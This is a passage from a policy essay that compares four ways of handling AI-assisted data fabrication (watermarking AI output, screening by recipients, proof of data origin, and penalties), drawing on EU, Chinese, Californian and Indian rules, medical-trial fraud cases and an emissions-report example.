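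India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. The amended rules require labels and, where feasible, embedded records of origin for synthetic audio and visual material that looks real and depicts a person or event. They do not cover text or numerical data. They also exempt the routine, good-faith preparation of documents and research material, unless it results in a false document or electronic record.

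The table applies each set of rules to the examples. "Probably" marks an interpretation that the rules don't settle.

| Output | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 500-row table from a chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Generated series in a CSV file for people to read | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Trial data from a program run on the user's computer | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
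| Chart drawn by a large provider's image generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The American power plant in the running example would file its report in the United States, so Article 50 wouldn't normally apply. The commentary might still carry Claude's watermark.

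## Should marking or detection be required?

The EU requires AI providers to mark their output. Governments could instead require recipients of data to screen it, require producers of genuine data to prove its origin, or punish fabrication whatever tool the forger used. They could also combine these policies.

| Policy | Who pays | Whom it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking by providers | AI companies, and writers who come under suspicion because of a mark | People who submit a marked model's output with few changes | Forgers alter the output or use an unmarked model or program |
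| Screening by recipients | Journals, regulators, auditors and exchanges, and honest people whose data gets flagged | Forgers whose data contains detectable traces or mistakes | Careful forgeries pass, and detectors become outdated |
| Evidence of origin | Producers of genuine data | Anyone who can't supply matching original records | Forgers tamper with the measurement or invent the records too |
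| Penalties for fabrication | Offenders, investigators and courts | Anyone proved to have fabricated data, with or without AI | Fines deter few people if investigators rarely discover fraud |

### The case for marking

Marking costs providers little. Anthropic reports that its text watermark adds no tokens and barely affects speed, so Claude costs the same to run and use. Marking also covers people who don't try to hide their use of AI, who are probably the majority. If officials in the Henan case had known that AI wrote the submissions, they might have checked the facts before relying on them.

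A watermark test can have a low and predictable false positive rate, because text written without the key should match it only by chance, whether or not the writer is a native speaker. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It caught substantially fewer passages on mathematics, where word choice is less flexible. A commentary full of emissions figures would probably be closer to mathematics.

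These results are no better than those of the best ordinary detectors. In the 2026 test described earlier, Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts with no false alarms. But Pangram has to be kept up to date with the style of each new model, whereas a watermark doesn't depend on style.

A legal requirement to mark AI output also removes a commercial reason not to. Willison (2024) quotes a report on a 2023 OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and put the companies that adopted it at a disadvantage. A law that binds every provider addresses this disadvantage only where it applies. OpenAI is introducing watermarks for ChatGPT in the EU but has not made them a global default.

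### Unmarked models and altered output

A determined forger can avoid the watermark by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December.

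His estimate comes from general benchmark scores, which don't measure skill at fabricating data. Even a much longer delay would hardly matter for fabrication, because GPT-4o produced convincing patient tables in 2024, and a forger can continue a plant's emissions record with a small forecasting model or a few lines of Python. Marking the output of every leading chatbot would not prevent this.

A forger can also start with marked text and alter it. Rijo's article reports that detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI said in 2024 that an earlier version of its watermark was "trivial" to get around, for example by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke expects this weakness to last (*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke 2026).

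Anthropic replies that if someone replaces every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair answer for an essay but not for measurements, because the power-plant employee could change every forecast reading by 1 ppm without making the readings any more genuine.

Lisinska and Castro (2024) opposed the EU requirement in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, arguing that watermarking may not be feasible or effective for some types of media. Generated time series are a good example, since no established watermark works across the different kinds of generator.

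Readers may also treat an unmarked document as authentic, which Southern (2026) warns against in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Suppose AI writes 30% of plant commentaries and the available tests detect marks in 40% of those. A commentary with no detected mark still has about a one-in-five chance of being AI-written, and even if a person wrote it, that would not show that the readings are authentic.

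### Who can read the marks

A mark is little use to a journal or regulator that can't test for it. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the type of watermark that Claude uses, supports the EU law but told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). Public tools for images are better than those for text but still need work, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which covers 13 companies.

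OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it may miss watermarks or produce false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

Security is another reason to restrict access to detectors. In *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper for the technology industry association CCIA, Barata Mir (2025) points out that fully open detection can make a mark less robust. A forger with unlimited access could keep editing a text until it passed. Giving access only to regulators and journals, and logging their queries, would reduce this risk, although small journals might struggle to get approval from every provider.

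### Marks on people's own work

A mark can cast suspicion on someone who wrote a text and used AI only to improve it. In an example from Axios, a communications team asks Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release, and the release then carries an AI mark. In Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, some Claude users fear that readers will assume the AI did all the work. Many had cancelled their subscriptions after the watermark announcement.

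The burden may fall more heavily on people who write in a second language, even though the test's false positive rate should be the same for everyone. They have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate or polish their work, so more of their documents will carry real marks. *AI's Rubberstamp*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, cites a British Council estimate that English has roughly four non-native speakers for every native one.

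If Claude only makes a few corrections to a text, its watermark may not be detectable, but it probably will be if Claude translates the text. The copyright research centre CREATe considers it reasonable, at scale, for the watermark not to distinguish text Claude wrote entirely from text it contributed to. That may be practical for a provider, but readers still have to find out what the AI did.

*We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, warns that people will make uninformed snap judgements about AI use. A journal could prevent some of these by telling editors that a mark alone is not a reason to reject a paper. If authors have to declare how they used AI, an editor could compare the mark with the declaration and ask about any discrepancy.

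Barata Mir argues that if the rules are so vague that companies label most of what people see online, the labels will mean very little. He also points out that Article 50 is about whether content is synthetic, not whether it is true. The CCIA has an interest in narrow rules because it represents companies that would have to do the marking, but both points are sound.

### Does a watermark make writing worse?

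*AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who considers it unacceptable for a writing tool to lose even "an iota" of clarity or quality for the sake of a hidden mark. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a similar criticism, that a watermark sometimes leads a model to choose a less precise word.

Two academics who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice dispute the claim that the rules make AI writing worse, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed, and a European Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI writing worse.

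Whether marking should be required depends partly on the method. A green list can push a model towards a word it had rated lower, but Claude's method shouldn't make word choices worse on average. The exception for short texts probably exists because they offer few word choices, so a provider would have to influence each one more strongly to leave a detectable mark.

Google compared user ratings for almost 20 million Gemini responses, according to CEPA, and found no significant difference. That is good evidence against a large loss of quality. But user ratings are a crude measure, and few people would give a thumbs-down because one word in an emissions report was slightly less exact. No experiment can prove that the loss is zero, so Gruber's standard is impossible to verify.

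### The case for screening

Screening can catch output from unmarked models. If it includes forensic checks such as last-digit tests, it can also catch data that someone made up by hand.

Mo and colleagues argue for earlier screening in medicine because journals usually correct the record too late. Retractions come about 34 months after publication on average. They cite a 2025 study that traced 1,330 retracted trials into 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of these analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Their authors later corrected only 5% of the affected reviews.

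Their main example of successful screening is a review of the drug ivermectin by Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews. Before including a trial, the reviewers checked whether it had been retracted, and whether it had been registered in advance and approved by an ethics committee. They also considered whether the authors, reporting and results were plausible. In the first update, these checks excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining evidence showed no clear reduction in deaths.

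None of those checks requires an AI detector, so the example supports careful screening in general but offers little evidence on whether journals should run statistical tests for AI-generated data.

### What compulsory screening could get wrong

Even a small false positive rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones when fabrication is rare. Mo and colleagues warn that a wrong flag can delay sound evidence and damage reputations. They are particularly concerned about risk scores based on a researcher's country, institution or co-authors, because these can cast suspicion on people for what others did.

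The groups most often flagged may also be the least able to defend themselves. In the 2023 test, detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Meyer notes in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers* that the detectors reclassified those essays as human after the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the language more sophisticated. The detectors thus penalised honest writers while letting AI-edited essays through. Newer detectors have done much better on essays by non-native speakers.

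Detectors also become less reliable as new models appear. TAB-AUDIT, for example, missed most of the fabricated papers from a newer model than the one it was trained on. A detector named in a regulation might be obsolete before the regulation took effect. A requirement that recipients regularly test their detectors and publish the error rates would stay useful for longer. Mo and colleagues also call for documented error rates, and expect forgers to adapt to any check that becomes routine.

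Screening takes a lot of staff time if people have to examine the data carefully. *Anaesthesia* received about 166 randomised trials a year during Carlisle's audit, and his most difficult spreadsheet took at least 24 hours to analyse. If every spreadsheet took 24 hours, the journal would need about 4,000 hours a year, or more than two full-time employees. Most would take far less time, but smaller journals might have nobody qualified to analyse them. Mo and colleagues want institutions to share screening tools so that poorer countries and journals don't have to buy their own.

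### Proof that data is genuine

The third policy requires people who submit genuine data to keep and produce evidence of its origin. It works regardless of how a forger invented the numbers, but it burdens honest producers, who must store original files, protect patients' privacy and perhaps replace instruments that can't sign their measurements.

In the United States, the drug regulator's rules on electronic records already require time-stamped audit trails, which log when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Someone who replaced a patient's blood pressure reading would leave a record of the change, unless they could also alter the log. But if a doctor invented the original reading, the log would accurately record when the doctor entered it without revealing that it was invented.

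Since 2018, medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required reports of clinical trials to state whether the authors will share patient data, but the authors can answer no. Carlisle recommended that editors review individual patient data before publishing any randomised trial. His audit supports this, since he rarely found false data without the patient records. However, the trials for which he had those records were not a random sample.

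Cochrane has backed INSPECT-SR, a checklist with 21 checks of whether a trial is trustworthy. It recommends that reviewers apply them before extracting any data. In 2024, the US drug regulator signed a three-year agreement with the company CluePoints to develop AI for overseeing trials. CluePoints' software compares data from different hospitals in the same trial, so it can't help if only one hospital took part.

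Financial rules rely on certification by named people and on outside evidence. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must certify its periodic financial reports. Auditing standards treat evidence from an independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, so an auditor might confirm a balance with the bank instead of accepting the company's spreadsheet. An exchange can compare a disputed price history with its own record of trades.

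American power plants face stricter rules than most medical researchers. A plant must code every hourly reading, test its emissions monitors daily with gas of known concentration, and compare them with a separate reference method once or twice a year. The employee in the example would therefore have had to invent about 42 daily tests as well as six weeks of readings. In the EU's emissions trading system, an accredited outside verifier must check each plant's annual emissions report.

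These rules require records, tests and signatures, but none requires anyone to run an AI detector on the numbers. They share a weakness in that the suspected company or researcher often holds the original records. Monitors that digitally signed their readings would reduce this problem, but inspections would still be needed.

### Penalties for fabrication

A penalty for fabrication applies equally to a forecast from Chronos, the output of a Python program and figures typed by hand, with or without a watermark. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, US federal law doesn't generally require disclosure that AI generated ordinary content, but the law against deceiving consumers still applies. A separate rule bans fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation.

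The US Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a required emissions report or tamper with a required monitor, punishable by up to two years in prison for a first offence. The plant employee could therefore be prosecuted whether or not anyone could show that a model had produced the readings. Prosecutors would have to prove that the employee knew the readings were false.

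Penalties deter fraud only if offenders think they could be caught. Suppose false readings save a plant $100,000 and have a 5% chance of being discovered. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If better records raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $200,000 would be enough.

The Colorado operators had trusted their consultants but still paid about $2 million, an average of roughly $5,800 for each of the 344 drilling sites. Such payments give operators a reason to check what consultants send them, but very large penalties for honest reliance could be unfair, especially if a small company can't afford to repeat the measurements.

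### What should follow a flag

Mo and colleagues want automated flags to set priorities for human review and never to serve as verdicts. For the power plant, that could mean the following steps:

1. Check for an innocent explanation, such as properly coded substitute values or a steady period of operation.
2. Ask the plant to explain the readings and supply the monitor's original files, its maintenance log and its daily test results, without accusing anyone.
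3. Compare these with records that other organisations hold, such as coal invoices and electricity sales.
4. If the discrepancy remains, pass the case to an investigator and give the plant the evidence and a chance to respond.

When an editor suspects fabrication, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends asking the author for an explanation and, where appropriate, the raw data, then contacting the author's institution if the answer is unsatisfactory. In research funded by US public health agencies, a finding of misconduct requires proof that someone probably fabricated the data intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which excludes honest error. A detector's score doesn't measure intent, so it can't meet that standard by itself.

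Forensic checks of a spreadsheet may not reveal that its data were invented. Four of the 12 refined datasets that Taloni and colleagues made with GPT-4o passed every check. An editor should therefore ask for records that are harder to invent, such as files exported directly from an instrument, signed consent forms or the pharmacy's log of who received which drug.

Sometimes an honest researcher will have lost the files. A journal can then decline to publish because nobody can verify the data, without deciding whether anyone committed fraud. Similarly, an emissions regulator could treat the unverified hours as missing and apply the usual substitute values, which become less favourable to the plant after a long gap.

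Recipients should also request original records for a random sample of submissions that no detector has flagged. Then a request wouldn't automatically imply suspicion, and the results would help show how many forgeries detectors miss.
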